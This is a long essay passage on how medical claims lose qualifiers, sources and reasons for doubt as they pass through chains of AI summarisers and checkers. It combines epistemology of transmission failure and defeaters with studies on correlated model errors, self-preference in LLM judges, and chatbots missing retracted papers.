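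A checklist of qualifications, frequency and scope cut these false approvals by 24 to 76 points. Mohamed and colleagues also found that more detailed instructions preserved more facts. General instructions to be accurate are less reliable. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) describes a telephone game with 15 agents in which meaning drifted faster without an instruction to be as accurate as possible. But when Peters and Chin-Yee told models not to introduce inaccuracies, the odds of an overgeneralised summary nearly doubled. A clinic would do better to list what the AI must preserve than to ask it for accuracy.

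### One agent's error in a team

In a team of agents, text can travel in circles as well as along a line. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) describes how a false statement by one agent enters the input of others, reappears in their output, and gains credibility through repetition. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) defines the end result, false consensus, as a state in which the proportion of agents that have adopted the error stays above a chosen threshold for a set number of rounds. The damage starts with the claim's content. It then spreads to the stated confidence, because several agents agree, and to the link to the source, because their agreement hides that they all got the claim from one agent.

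Errors don't always grow, though. A later agent may soften or correct a false claim as well as repeat or amplify it, so *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) breaks each agent's text into single claims and follows the false ones from agent to agent. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) tries to predict how errors spread. It measures how each agent responds to a faulty input, then combines these measurements along the paths that messages take, much as one would measure *a* and *b* for each link in a chain. The tests covered six kinds of team in ten knowledge and reasoning settings. According to the analysis, spread depends on who passes messages to whom, where the error enters, and whose output counts as the team's answer. At the clinic, a mistake by the summariser can reach everything the drafting agent writes, while a mistake by an agent that only suggests a title may spread no further.

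Measured rates of how often errors spread between agents can be misleading. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) re-scores an experiment in which three agents planned a trip. An agent warning that a colleague has named the wrong airport has to mention that airport, and the AI judge had counted such warnings as new errors. A team that is good at catching mistakes could therefore appear to be spreading them.

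### Answers and the sources they cite

Many people get answers from AI with links attached, but the linked pages do not always support the claims. The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, tested this with the BBC for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists at 22 organisations in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Sourcing problems, such as a cited page that did not support the claim, were the most common (31% of answers), followed by problems with accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%). Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, and each of the others in less than 25%.

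One of Gemini's answers attributed a claim about Elon Musk to a Wikipedia page. That page attributed it to "some media outlets" and cited an article in *Le Monde*, which was behind a paywall, so the claim couldn't be traced further. The raters were journalists judging how AI products treat journalism, which may have made them strict. But in the BBC's own ratings, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37% over some months of development.

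Newer results suggest that accuracy and support can move in opposite directions. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) reports a test of the AI answers at the top of Google's search results. Oumi, which sells tools for detecting unsupported claims, found that 91% of 1,609 answers were correct, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported by the cited passages. On 158 questions that Oumi put to both an older and a newer version, the share of correct answers rose from 89% to 94%, while the share that were both correct and fully supported fell from 52% to 38%. The standard is strict, since one unsupported side remark fails an answer, and an AI judge applied it. Still, a reliabilist could be satisfied with 94% accuracy, even though a pharmacist who follows the links may be unable to tell from them whether a particular answer is correct.

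AI systems often don't name their sources. In *AI News Audit*, Bridgman and Owen (2026) asked four models with web search about 140 Canadian news articles. The answers linked to a Canadian news site 52% of the time but named a Canadian source in the text only 28% of the time. When the question asked for sources, the models named one 74% to 97% of the time, depending on the model. Bridgman and Owen conclude that these omissions are mostly due to how the systems are designed. The omissions matter more in a chain than in a single conversation, because a link is easily lost when the next system copies only the text.

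### What stronger models could fix

Anyone who cuts 195 words to 50 has to leave out most of the details. A stronger model could choose better which ones to keep, but it could not keep them all. The reversible edits that Laban and colleagues tested don't require leaving anything out, and models have quickly improved at them. GPT-4o preserved 14.7% of the content after 20 edits, and GPT-5.4, released 16 months later, preserved 71.5%. Models released since then probably lose less.

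Compression doesn't explain overstatement. The experts at *NEJM Journal Watch* also shortened the articles, and keeping the past tense in "lowered" takes hardly more room than writing "lowers". Among the models that Peters and Chin-Yee tested, which date from early 2025 or before, most of the newer, more capable ones overgeneralised more than the older ones, though Claude models of both generations stayed close to the original articles. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that people who rate answers during training may prefer confident, widely applicable ones. If so, the remedy is to change what training rewards, and a more capable model trained in the same way might just overstate more fluently.

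### Which words of the drug claim go first

Suppose the trial article says, "In our trial, patients over 65 who took the drug had about 20% fewer strokes over two years than those on a placebo, though the benefit may be smaller in people with kidney disease." The experiments suggest what would happen to each part of this claim when AI systems pass it on.

| Words in the article | Likely fate | Evidence |
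|---|---|---|
| "though the benefit may be smaller in people with kidney disease" | Disappears within a step or two | Half of hedges and reported opinions went after one step (Ghafouri and Ferrara) |
| "over two years" | Disappears early | Durations rarely lasted, and the dulaglutide summary lost its 26 weeks |
| "In our trial" | Disappears early, along with the link to the source | Most answers did not name a source unless asked (Bridgman and Owen) |
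| "had fewer strokes" | Becomes "lowers the risk of stroke" | Summaries moved results into the present tense (Peters and Chin-Yee) |
| "about 20%" | May lose "about", or disappear altogether | Checkers missed changed qualifiers (Kaliutau), and most percentages were lost |
| "patients over 65" | Often survives a single summary | Medical summaries usually still named the patient group |
| "the drug", "strokes" | Survive | The main subject of a text was the most durable part |

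In the drug example, the age limit may be more likely to survive than assumed so far. In the medical examples that Peters and Chin-Yee print, the summary nearly always states what kind of patient was studied, but doses, time limits and comparisons drop out. With only two AI links, then, the pharmacist is quite likely to read that the drug lowers the risk of stroke in patients over 65. That may be good enough for a 70-year-old with healthy kidneys. But the clause about kidneys, which a 70-year-old with kidney disease needed, was the most likely to be dropped, and a pharmacist who sees only the draft has no reason to look for it.

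## When does checking one AI with another add no support?

A clinic might try to catch a dropped clause by having a second AI system approve each draft before the pharmacist sees it. How much this approval supports the draft depends on what the second system looks at, and on how often it makes the same mistakes as the first. At worst, the second system would have approved the draft whether or not it was wrong, so its approval gives the pharmacist no more reason to believe the claim.

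### The twins and the passport

Philosophers have studied a similar problem in reasoning. A good argument normally passes the justification for its premises on to its conclusion. In one of Crispin Wright's examples, someone learns that Jones has eaten a large risotto of poisonous toadstools. This is a reason to believe that Jones has absorbed a lethal dose, and therefore that Jones will soon die.

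In another of Wright's examples, Jessica and Jocelyn are twins nobody can tell apart. You see a girl who looks just like Jessica, conclude that she is Jessica, and infer that she is not Jocelyn. The inference is valid, but it gives you no reason to rule out Jocelyn. The girl's looks support the belief that she is Jessica only if you already have some other reason to think she isn't Jocelyn, for example that Jocelyn is abroad. This is a transmission failure, which occurs when an inference adds no support to its conclusion because its premise is supported only if the conclusion already is.

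Now suppose you see the girl's passport, and it gives her name as Jessica. The same inference works, because Jocelyn would have a different passport. You don't need a separate reason to rule out Jocelyn first.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transmission of Justification and Warrant* (2013) gives three conditions for justification to transmit from a premise to a conclusion:

- the person has justification for the premise, based on some evidence;
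- the person knows that the conclusion follows from the premise;
- the person's justification for the conclusion comes at least partly from meeting the other two conditions.

Someone who knows that Jocelyn is abroad fails only the last condition. Their justification for believing that the girl is not Jocelyn comes from that knowledge, not from how the girl looks.

Transmission is therefore more demanding than closure, which requires only that a person who meets the first two conditions also has justification for the conclusion, whatever its source. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transmission and Transmission Failure in Epistemology* illustrates the difference with two unrelated pigs. If Albert is a pig and Brutus belongs to the same species, then Brutus is a pig, but not because Albert is one. Similarly, a pharmacist can be justified in trusting a draft that has passed a check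 even if the check added nothing to that justification.

### A summary that reads like the paper

Suppose someone checks a summary by reading it and reasons as follows:

1. This summary reads as if drawn from the cited paper.
2. So it is drawn from the paper.
3. So it is not an invention that reads that way.

A language model can write an invented summary in the same style as an accurate one. The summary's style therefore supports step 2 only if the reader already has reason to think the model rarely invents things. A clinic that has compared several hundred summaries with the papers they summarize has such a reason. But then the comparisons support step 3, and reading the summary adds no further support.

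Reading the summary can even count slightly against step 3. Suppose that 80% of summaries come from the paper, 10% are inventions that read as if they did, and 10% are obviously garbled. Finding that a summary reads well rules out only the garbled ones, so the probability that it comes from the paper rises from 0.80 to 0.89, and the probability that it is a convincing invention rises from 0.10 to 0.11. Jake Chandler noticed the same pattern in a case about zebras, as *Wright, Okasha and Chandler on transmission failure* explains. Seeing a striped animal in an enclosure makes it a little more likely both that it is a zebra and that it is a painted mule.

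Opening the paper adds support, as the passport does. Suppose a genuine summary would always match the paper, while an invented one would match only one time in a hundred. A match then lowers the probability that the summary was invented from 11% to about 0.1%.

James Pryor disagrees with Wright. He argues that an experience can justify a belief even if you have no prior reason to think the experience is not misleading. On this view, seeing your hand can justify you in believing that there is a material world, even though arguing from your hand to a material world would not persuade someone who already doubted that there is one. Someone who took the same view of text could say that a convincing summary justifies step 2 by default, and step 3 along with it. But a clinic sets up a check because it has doubts about the drafts, so an argument that cannot settle those doubts is of little use to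 it.

Moretti and Piazza, in *When warrant transmits and when it doesn't*, describe a case in which a second source does help. A passenger travelling from London to Edinburgh sees a sign for Newcastle, and so knows that the train has not reached Edinburgh. Five minutes later, the ticket controller says that they are not yet in Scotland. The controller's word would have been a good enough reason to believe that the train was not in Edinburgh, even without the sign. A useful second checker likewise gives a reason that would be enough without the first. Moretti and Piazza also offer a counterexample to Wright's condition for transmission failure, so an argument that meets the condition may still add some support for its conclusion.

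### From one mind to several

Wright's account concerns inferences that one person makes. Martin Davies likewise described transmission failure as what happens in one person's thinking that is equivalent to begging the question against someone else. In a chain of reliance, one system might find that a summary reads well, another might report that it is genuine, and the pharmacist might conclude that nobody invented it. No person or system in the chain makes the whole inference, so we need to explain why Wright's diagnosis should apply.

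If the pharmacist learns how the systems reached their verdict, the pharmacist can go through the argument alone, and it fails as before. A pharmacist who doesn't know may reasonably assume that the checker opened the paper, and an evidentialist might count that pharmacist as justified. But this justification comes from the pharmacist's beliefs about checkers, and it disappears once the pharmacist learns what this one did. A reliabilist would ask whether the checker would have rejected a fabrication, and dividing the steps among several systems doesn't change the answer.

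However, a chain can also provide more support than one mind could alone. If the second system did open the paper, its report can let the pharmacist benefit from evidence without having seen it, much as the twins' mother could tell you which girl you were looking at.

### Asking a source about itself

Asking an informant whether she is sincere is pointless, because an insincere informant would also say yes. Marc Alspector-Kelly uses this example to explain why an inquiry is bound to fail when its method would report that a condition held even if it didn't. He concludes that such inquiries cannot provide warrant. He uses "warrant" to mean whatever turns a true belief into knowledge, and distinguishes it from justification.

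Asking a language model whether its own answer is right is similar, except that a model sometimes rejects its own answer. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model sees a question and its earlier answer, and replies only "Y" or "N" to whether the answer is correct. The value of a "Y" depends on how much more often the model gives it to right answers than to wrong ones. If the model gives a "Y" to 95% of both, the "Y" adds no support, but if it gives one to 95% of right answers and half of wrong ones, the likelihood ratio is 1.9.

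Models have a mixed record at checking and correcting their own work. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that self-correction without outside feedback often made results worse, partly because models changed right answers to wrong ones. Outside checks or stronger feedback improved results in every case it compares. In one code-repair test, GPT-4 succeeded 33.3% of the time with its own feedback and 52.6% with feedback from people. But *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that even small models became much better at judging their own solutions after being trained to do so, and could then judge other models' solutions too.

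Checking one AI with another probably works best when the answer contains what the second model needs to check it. A model can redo a calculation, but it can't tell from a summary whether the trial article had a clause about kidney disease.

A related problem arises when someone uses a source's outputs to show that the source is reliable. Philosophers call this bootstrapping, and Jonathan Vogel and Stewart Cohen drew attention to it in the early 2000s. Vogel imagined a driver, Roxanne, who has never tested her fuel gauge. She sees that it reads "full", concludes that the tank is full, and infers that the gauge was right. After doing this many times, she concludes that the gauge is reliable, but she would have reached the same conclusion with a broken gauge.

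Vogel intended this as an objection to reliabilism. On that view, if the gauge is reliable, each of Roxanne's beliefs about the tank seems to be justified, and so does her conclusion about the gauge. Cohen argued that the problem affects any theory on which a source can give us knowledge before we know it is reliable. A reliabilist can answer that comparing a gauge with itself is not a reliable test, since every gauge would pass. That seems right, although it again depends on how we describe the process.

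A clinic could easily test a summariser much as Roxanne tests her gauge. It might compare 200 drafts with a database of "key findings" from the articles and record that 97% matched, without noticing that the same summariser had filled in the database.

### Semantic laundering

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, argue that common agent software treats claims as better supported than they are. They define a claim's warrant as a set of observations and the rules of inference that lead from them to the claim. A step increases the warrant only if it adds new observations or new rules that someone has established independently, such as a mathematical derivation. Semantic laundering occurs when a weakly warranted claim passes through a boundary, such as a call to a software tool, and the system then treats it as strongly warranted although nothing has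 increased its warrant.

In their medical example, an agent calls an "expert" tool that is really another language model. The tool's output, a diagnosis of pneumonia and a prescription for amoxicillin, is a guess with a confidence of 0.65. The software records this guess as an observation, and the agent may then state it as fact.

To prevent this, they divide tools into three classes:

| Class | What it does | Example | Can its output count as an observation? |
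|---|---|---|---|
| Observer | Reports the state of the outside world | A sensor or a database query | Yes |
| Computation | Transforms observations by a fixed procedure | Sorting or filtering | Yes |
| Generator | Produces new claims | A language model | No |

When the drafting agent in the drug example calls the summariser, the software may record the summariser's paragraph the same way it records a result from the clinic's drug interaction database.

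Romanchuk and Bondar also offer a proof that circular justification is inevitable in such software, which they call the theorem of inevitable self-licensing. They assume that the software treats agents' and tools' outputs as the same type of claim, that it accepts any tool's result as an observation, and that claims from language models can affect whether it asserts a claim outright, asserts it conditionally or refuses to assert it. The proof has six steps:

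1. An agent, which is a language model, generates a claim.
2. A tool passes this claim to another language model, which generates a second claim in response.
3. The software accepts the second claim as an observation, because it came from a tool.
4. The software uses the second claim to decide the status of the agent's claim.
5. Both claims are of the same type, so a claim of that type determines the status of the agent's claim.
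6. The agent's claim therefore owes its status partly to a product of the same process that generated it.

They conclude that using one language model to judge another is unsound unless the software distinguishes the classes of tool, and that better models would not help.

### Influence is not circularity

This proof establishes less than Romanchuk and Bondar say. Justification is circular when the support for a claim depends on that claim, but the proof shows only that one model's output influences the status of another model's output. Step 6 also treats two processes of the same type as the same process, but the two models might have different training, and the second might have opened the trial article.

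The same steps would apply to people. Suppose one physician makes a diagnosis, another gives a second opinion, and the hospital uses that opinion to decide how firmly to state the diagnosis. The second opinion is also a claim produced by a similar process, but nobody would call this circular. Romanchuk and Bondar could reply that the second physician adds an observation by examining the patient. But some second opinions use only the original scans and notes, and they are still worth having.

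In Romanchuk and Bondar's sample code, a generator's output always has weak warrant, however good the generator. A reliabilist will deny this. If a summariser has matched the article in 594 of 600 comparisons, its next summary is strong evidence of what the article says. The 600 comparisons are also observations, so even by their own definition, a claim from this summariser should be able to have more than weak warrant.

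Passing a claim through a tool adds no support to it. The check can also be circular. Suppose the drafting agent writes that the drug works for all adults, then tells another model that the trial found this and asks whether the guidance is justified. If the other model has no other evidence, its approval depends on the claim it is supposed to check.

### What two checkers are worth

Most checks fall between this case and the ticket controller. Suppose two checkers each approve 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones. A single approval has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.1, or 9. If their errors are independent, both approve a true claim 81% of the time and a false one 1% of the time, so the two approvals together have a likelihood ratio of 81. If they always err together, the second approval adds no support and the ratio stays at 9.

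Now suppose the checkers judge separately half the time, and the other half a single draw settles both verdicts. The probabilities that both approve are:

true claim: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.81 = 0.855

false claim: 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.055

The likelihood ratio is about 15.5, so when the checkers share half their verdicts, they lose far more than half the benefit of independence. Nearly all the false claims that both approve come from the shared half.

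Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that allows for any degree of dependence. If the checkers accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between these errors, the probability that both accept a false claim is:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

A correlation of 0 means the errors are unrelated. If both rates are 0.1, the formula becomes 0.01 + 0.09ρ, and a correlation of 0.5 gives 0.055, as before. The table assumes the same correlation for mistakes about true claims and a starting probability of 0.10 for the claim.

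| Correlation | Both approve a true claim | Both approve a false claim | Likelihood ratio | Probability after both approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 81 | 0.90 |
| 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.03 | 26 | 0.74 |
| 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 19 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.06 | 15.5 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 9 | 0.50 |

A single approval also raises the probability to 0.50, so the second checker adds nothing only in the last row. At a correlation of 0.39, the second checker still doubles the likelihood ratio, though an independent one would multiply it by nine.

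The checkers' sources also matter. If both checkers compare the draft with the summary and neither opens the article, both will miss any mistake in the summary, however different they are from each other. Adding more checkers that read only the draft and the summary would not help.

### How often models share mistakes

The correlation of 0.39 comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine language models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were logically related, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes that k judges are worth, if the average correlation between their errors is φ, is:

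k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and adding more judges of the same kind could never raise that number above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When they were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, barely better than the best single model at 71.8%, and on two other sets of questions the best model beat the panel.

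Many of these items were ambiguous, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings that most people didn't share. But models also share mistakes on factual questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) likewise found that confident errors recurred across models from different companies. It also found that a model's agreement with itself is evidence of correctness only under some conditions.

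Choosing a checker from another company helps less than one might expect. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models, using both their answers and simple classifiers that read a verdict from a model's internal activity. With one type of classifier, the correlation was 0.36 for same-family pairs and 0.26 for mixed pairs, but the share of false claims that both members accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, mixed pairs did slightly worse. The benefit is limited because lower correlation reduces only one of the formula's two terms, and a checker from another family may also be less accurate.

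Using more capable models may not solve the problem either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models made more similar errors. It also found that two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong. More accurate models will make fewer mistakes overall, but each may miss a larger share of the other's mistakes.

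A clinic can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave pairs of models a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. Counting these cases gives a minimum for how often the models are wrong together. The count misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are then consistent. A clinic could ask whether the trial included people under 65 and, separately, whether it excluded them, but two models that had learned the same wrong answer would pass this check.

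### Judging their own work

Sometimes the checker is the same model that wrote the draft. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising physicians and then rank all eight answers to each question with authorship hidden. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other models ranked them, by 1.22 places on average and by nearly three for GPT-5.6 Sol. Writing better answers would not by itself produce this gap, because it compares rankings of the same answer. But the physicians' review was unfinished, so the results don't show whether a model or the other models judged its answers more accurately.

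*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) avoided this problem by using criteria that software can check, such as whether a text contains commas or a program passes a test. When an output failed a criterion, some models were over 50% more likely to mark it as passing if they had written it themselves. In the calculation above, a 50% increase in the share of false claims the checker approves, from 10% to 15%, lowers its likelihood ratio from 9 to 6. A majority vote of five models from different families reduced the bias but did not remove it.

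GPT-5 judged computer code correctly 97% of the time, but it was about 20 times as likely to overlook a failure in its own code as in code from unrelated models. A model that misunderstood a task when writing the code may misunderstand it in the same way when checking the code, so the difference need not be due to favouritism. Whatever the cause, someone relying on the check faces the same risk of a missed failure.

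Some of the preference may be for a familiar style. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models judge sets of story requirements. The sets were chosen from a common list, so they carried no clues of style. The preference disappeared when the models weren't told who had made each selection. They scored a selection higher when told it was their own, even if it wasn't. However, Ansari and colleagues found that revealing the authors' names slightly weakened the bias, so it is unclear how much names matter in general. Clinical guidance does have a style, so hiding the author's name from the checker is unlikely to be enough to remove the preference.

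### When AI text comes back as a source

A check can also become circular over time. Suppose the clinic publishes its guidance online, with "adults" where the trial article had "patients over 65". Three health websites copy the sentence. A year later, the drafting agent searches for evidence about the drug to update the guidance. It finds the clinic's own page and the three copies, all recommending the drug for adults, and cites all four in the new draft.

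Another clinic could count these four pages as one source at most. Kohli's formula gives the same result, since four votes with a correlation of 1 count as one. But the pages give this clinic no check on its earlier draft. Once the draft said "adults" and others copied it, the search would have found "adults" on those pages whether or not the word was correct, so the likelihood ratio is 1. The support here is circular because the pages are supposed to confirm the draft but have no basis other than the draft.

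Romanchuk and Bondar's classes of tool would not catch this. A database query counts as an observer, but if a language model wrote the text it returns, the query shows only that the text is in the database. The software would need to label the stored texts as well as the tools that fetch them.

The circle can be harder to see if the copied sentence ends up in a later model's training data. That model might approve "adults" without searching, and no log would connect its approval to the clinic's old draft. If two companies trained their models on the same copies, a pharmacist who consulted both models would seem to have two independent opinions. The trial article is outside the circle because the researchers wrote it before the first draft existed.

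## What happens to reasons for doubt along the chain?

Opening the trial article takes the pharmacist out of the circle, but the article may not be conclusive. Journals correct and retract articles, later trials conflict with earlier ones, and authors attach warnings to their own results. Any of these can be a defeater, and one person in the chain may learn of it without the patient ever hearing about it.

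### Two ways to undermine a claim

The philosopher John Pollock divided defeaters into two kinds, which Graham and Lyons, in *The Structure of Defeat*, define roughly as follows. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that the claim is false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to believe that one's grounds for the claim are inadequate. Hearing that a larger trial found no effect on strokes would give the patient a rebutting defeater. Hearing that the clinic's summariser often mixes up drugs with similar names would give the patient an undercutting one, because mix-ups cast doubt on the summary but are no evidence that the drug doesn't work.

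Undercutting and rebutting defeaters can lower confidence by different amounts. In the earlier calculation, a patient who gave the drug a 10% chance of working should have raised that to 30% after hearing through five fairly reliable links that it works. An undercutting defeater can cancel the report's effect and return the patient to 10%. A rebutting defeater can lower confidence below 10%. If the larger trial's result is ten times as likely when the drug doesn't work as when it does, the 30% falls to about 4%.

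Many defeaters only weaken a justification, and a further reason can defeat them. If the pharmacist explains that the mix-ups came from an old version of the software, the patient is back at 30%, but no higher, because the explanation restores the original grounds without adding to them. Someone could also undercut the larger trial, for instance by pointing out that its patients took half the usual dose.

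### Doubts a person has and doubts a person ought to have

Lackey draws a different distinction, between doubts a person has and doubts they ought to have given their evidence, which she calls normative defeaters. In one of her cases, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tells it, an eye doctor warns Persia that the drops he just gave her will make her vision unreliable for three hours. He is nearly always right, but this time the drops have no such effect. Persia ignores him for no good reason, walks out and sees a badger in the parking lot. She does not doubt that it is a badger, but she ought to, so on Lackey's view her belief is not justified.

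Graham and Lyons reject both of Lackey's categories. If someone has excellent evidence for a claim and a brain tumour then causes a conflicting belief, that belief is a defeater on Lackey's account. Graham and Lyons find this implausible. They prefer Pollock's account, on which only reasons can defeat, though they want to drop its evidentialism and keep its structure within a reliabilist theory. Persia still has a defeater on Pollock's account, because the doctor's warning is a reason whether or not she takes it seriously. Now suppose a patient believes the physician but also has a baseless conviction that all physicians lie. That conviction is a defeater on Lackey's account but not on Pollock's. Graham and Lyons seem right here, since the conviction doesn't change the patient's evidence.

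Other philosophers use "normative defeater" for evidence that a person doesn't have but should have. Graham and Lyons give the example of a letter under a doormat, where the person should have looked. A pharmacist who gets a journal's correction notices by email but hasn't opened them for months is in the same position. Unlike Persia, who heard the warning and ignored it, the pharmacist never saw the notice.

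### When only the speaker has the defeater

Later that day, Persia tells Fred about the badger. Fred has never heard about the eye drops and has good reason to think Persia is reliable. Lackey holds that Fred can know there was a badger, and be justified in believing it, even though Persia is not justified. If Lackey is right, Fred's justification can't simply be passed on from Persia.

Some philosophers have the opposite intuition. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they can reply that a warning serious enough to make Persia's belief improper also makes it improper for her to tell Fred, and for Fred to rely on her. Christopher Green defends this reply with a principle from the law of agency, that anyone who acts through another person is acting themselves. On this principle, Persia's faults count against Fred because he left the looking to her.

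Green's principle fits responsibility better than reasonableness. An employer may have to pay for an employee's carelessness without having been careless. Lackey's verdict also depends partly on the doctor having been wrong. If the drops had blurred Persia's vision and she had happened to be right about the badger, few people would say that Fred knew about it. But he would have exactly the same reasons to believe her, so an evidentialist would still call him justified.

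### Three versions of the drug example

Three changes to the drug example would each put the patient in Fred's position. In all three, the physician tells the patient that the drug will lower their risk of stroke, and the patient doesn't know about the problem.

| What goes wrong | Only the patient's evidence counts | Reliability of the whole chain counts | Evidence the patient should have had also counts |
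|---|---|---|---|
| The pharmacist knows of a correction and ignores it | Justified | Depends on how often corrections matter | Justified |
| The summariser drops the warning about kidney disease, which the patient has | Justified | Probably not justified | Doubtful |
| The journal retracts the article because the authors invented the data | Justified | Not justified, even before the retraction | Justified at first, less clearly later |

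In the first version, the pharmacist has read that the journal corrected the trial article, but passes the guidance on unchanged. The correction might fix a misspelt name, or it might cut the reported benefit to almost nothing. A reliabilist who counts the whole chain will ask what usually happens when this pharmacist ignores corrections. If serious corrections are rare, most of what patients hear will still be true, and the patient may keep enough justification even when the correction is serious. Counting evidence one should have had makes no difference to the patient, because nobody expects patients to read correction notices. That evidence would count against a pharmacist who had not read the notice, but this pharmacist has read it and has a defeater on any of the three views.

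In the second version, the summariser drops the authors' warning that the benefit may be smaller in people with kidney disease. The warning is a defeater only for a patient with kidney disease, for whom it partly undercuts the inference from the trial's overall result to their own case. The experiments on retelling suggest that AI links often lose such qualifications, so the chain may be reliable about patients in general but unreliable about those with kidney disease. This is the generality problem again, but the narrower description seems right here because the physician was talking about this patient. This is also the version in which the patient comes closest to having missed something, because someone who knows that they have kidney disease, and that it changes how many drugs work, has a reason to ask whether the trial's result applies to them.

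In the third version, the journal retracts the article after the clinic has written its guidance, because the authors invented the data. The fault was there from the start, so the patient never knew that the drug works. A reliabilist who counts the originator will say that the belief was never justified either. On Goldman's theory, a belief is also unjustified if the person had another reliable process available that would have led them to drop it. After the retraction, looking up the article would be such a process, but it is hardly "available" to a patient who has never heard of the article. If evidence that a person should have had also counts as a reason for doubt, a patient can't be at fault for missing yesterday's retraction, but one who has taken the drug for three years without ever asking whether the advice still stands is in a weaker position.

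The evidentialist gives the same verdict each time because the patient's evidence is the same. That verdict fairly assesses how reasonable the patient is, but it doesn't help anyone decide which of these clinics to visit.

### "If that were false, I would have heard"

The patient may have one more reason for confidence, which is that somebody would surely have said so by now if something were seriously wrong with the drug. Sanford Goldberg discusses this kind of reasoning in *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011). In *Having wrong assumptions about news coverage*, he gives a good use of it and a bad one. A fan who worries that a team will trade its star player can reasonably infer from the absence of news that the trade hasn't happened yet. But when Goldberg told a friend that extreme world poverty had fallen greatly over two decades, the friend denied it because he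 thought he would have heard. The news media had given the change little attention.

*The epistemology of absence-based inference* identifies epistemic coverage as Goldberg's central notion. Silence about problems with a drug is evidence against them only if someone is looking for problems, enough time has passed for them to find and publish any, and the news can reach the patient. Patients usually leave all of this to others. Goldberg has described something similar with young children, who can't spot reasons for doubt themselves but whose parents screen out much of what is false. He concludes that a child's knowledge depends partly on what goes on in other people's minds. Patients rely on clinics in a similar way.

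How much silence should reassure the patient depends on the probability *h* that they would hear of a problem if there were one. If there are no false alarms, silence multiplies the odds of a problem by 1 − *h*. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the journal has retracted the article. Silence lowers that chance to about 0.05% if the patient would hear of a retraction 99% of the time, but only to 4.1% if they would hear of it 18% of the time.

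In a chain of people, news of a retraction can arrive by chance, as when the physician sees it in a newspaper or a colleague mentions it at lunch. An AI system that works from its training or from a stored copy of an article has no such chance sources. Whether the patient can take the lack of news as a sign that the article still stands then depends on whether the system, or somebody else, checks for retractions.

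### What chatbots do with retracted papers

Most of the evidence suggests that when an AI system mentions no reason to doubt a claim, this is only weak evidence that none exists. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three models without web access the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted articles. All the articles had drawn wide attention online, and journals had retracted them at least nine months before the models' training data ended. The models still described 82% to 88% of them as not retracted. The best model recognised 18% as retracted, the figure used for *h* in the calculation above.

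Asking several models would not have helped much. All three missed the same 125 articles, compared with about 98 expected if their errors had been independent. Many of the wrong answers said only that the title and abstract gave no sign of a retraction, which suggests that the models were searching the text they were given rather than using anything they had learned about the article.

The training data may be part of the explanation. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, estimated that one public collection of scientific papers for training language models contains about 12,200 retracted papers. In a sample of these, 79% had no mention of the retraction anywhere in the collection. Missing data can't be the whole explanation, though, because Thelwall's articles were famous enough that the models had probably been trained on news of many of the retractions.

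Web access helps, but not reliably. In summer 2025, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested nine free AI tools on 15 retracted articles. They asked each tool for an overview of the topic, relevant articles and a summary of the retracted article, then asked whether the journal had retracted it and why. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five questions correctly for eight of the articles. Three tools designed for research did so for none. Depending on the tool, the overviews and lists included the retracted article without a warning for two to eight of the 15. The scoring was strict and counted an answer that called an article "heavily criticized" as wrong, but a pharmacist who reads that phrase doesn't learn that the journal has retracted the article.

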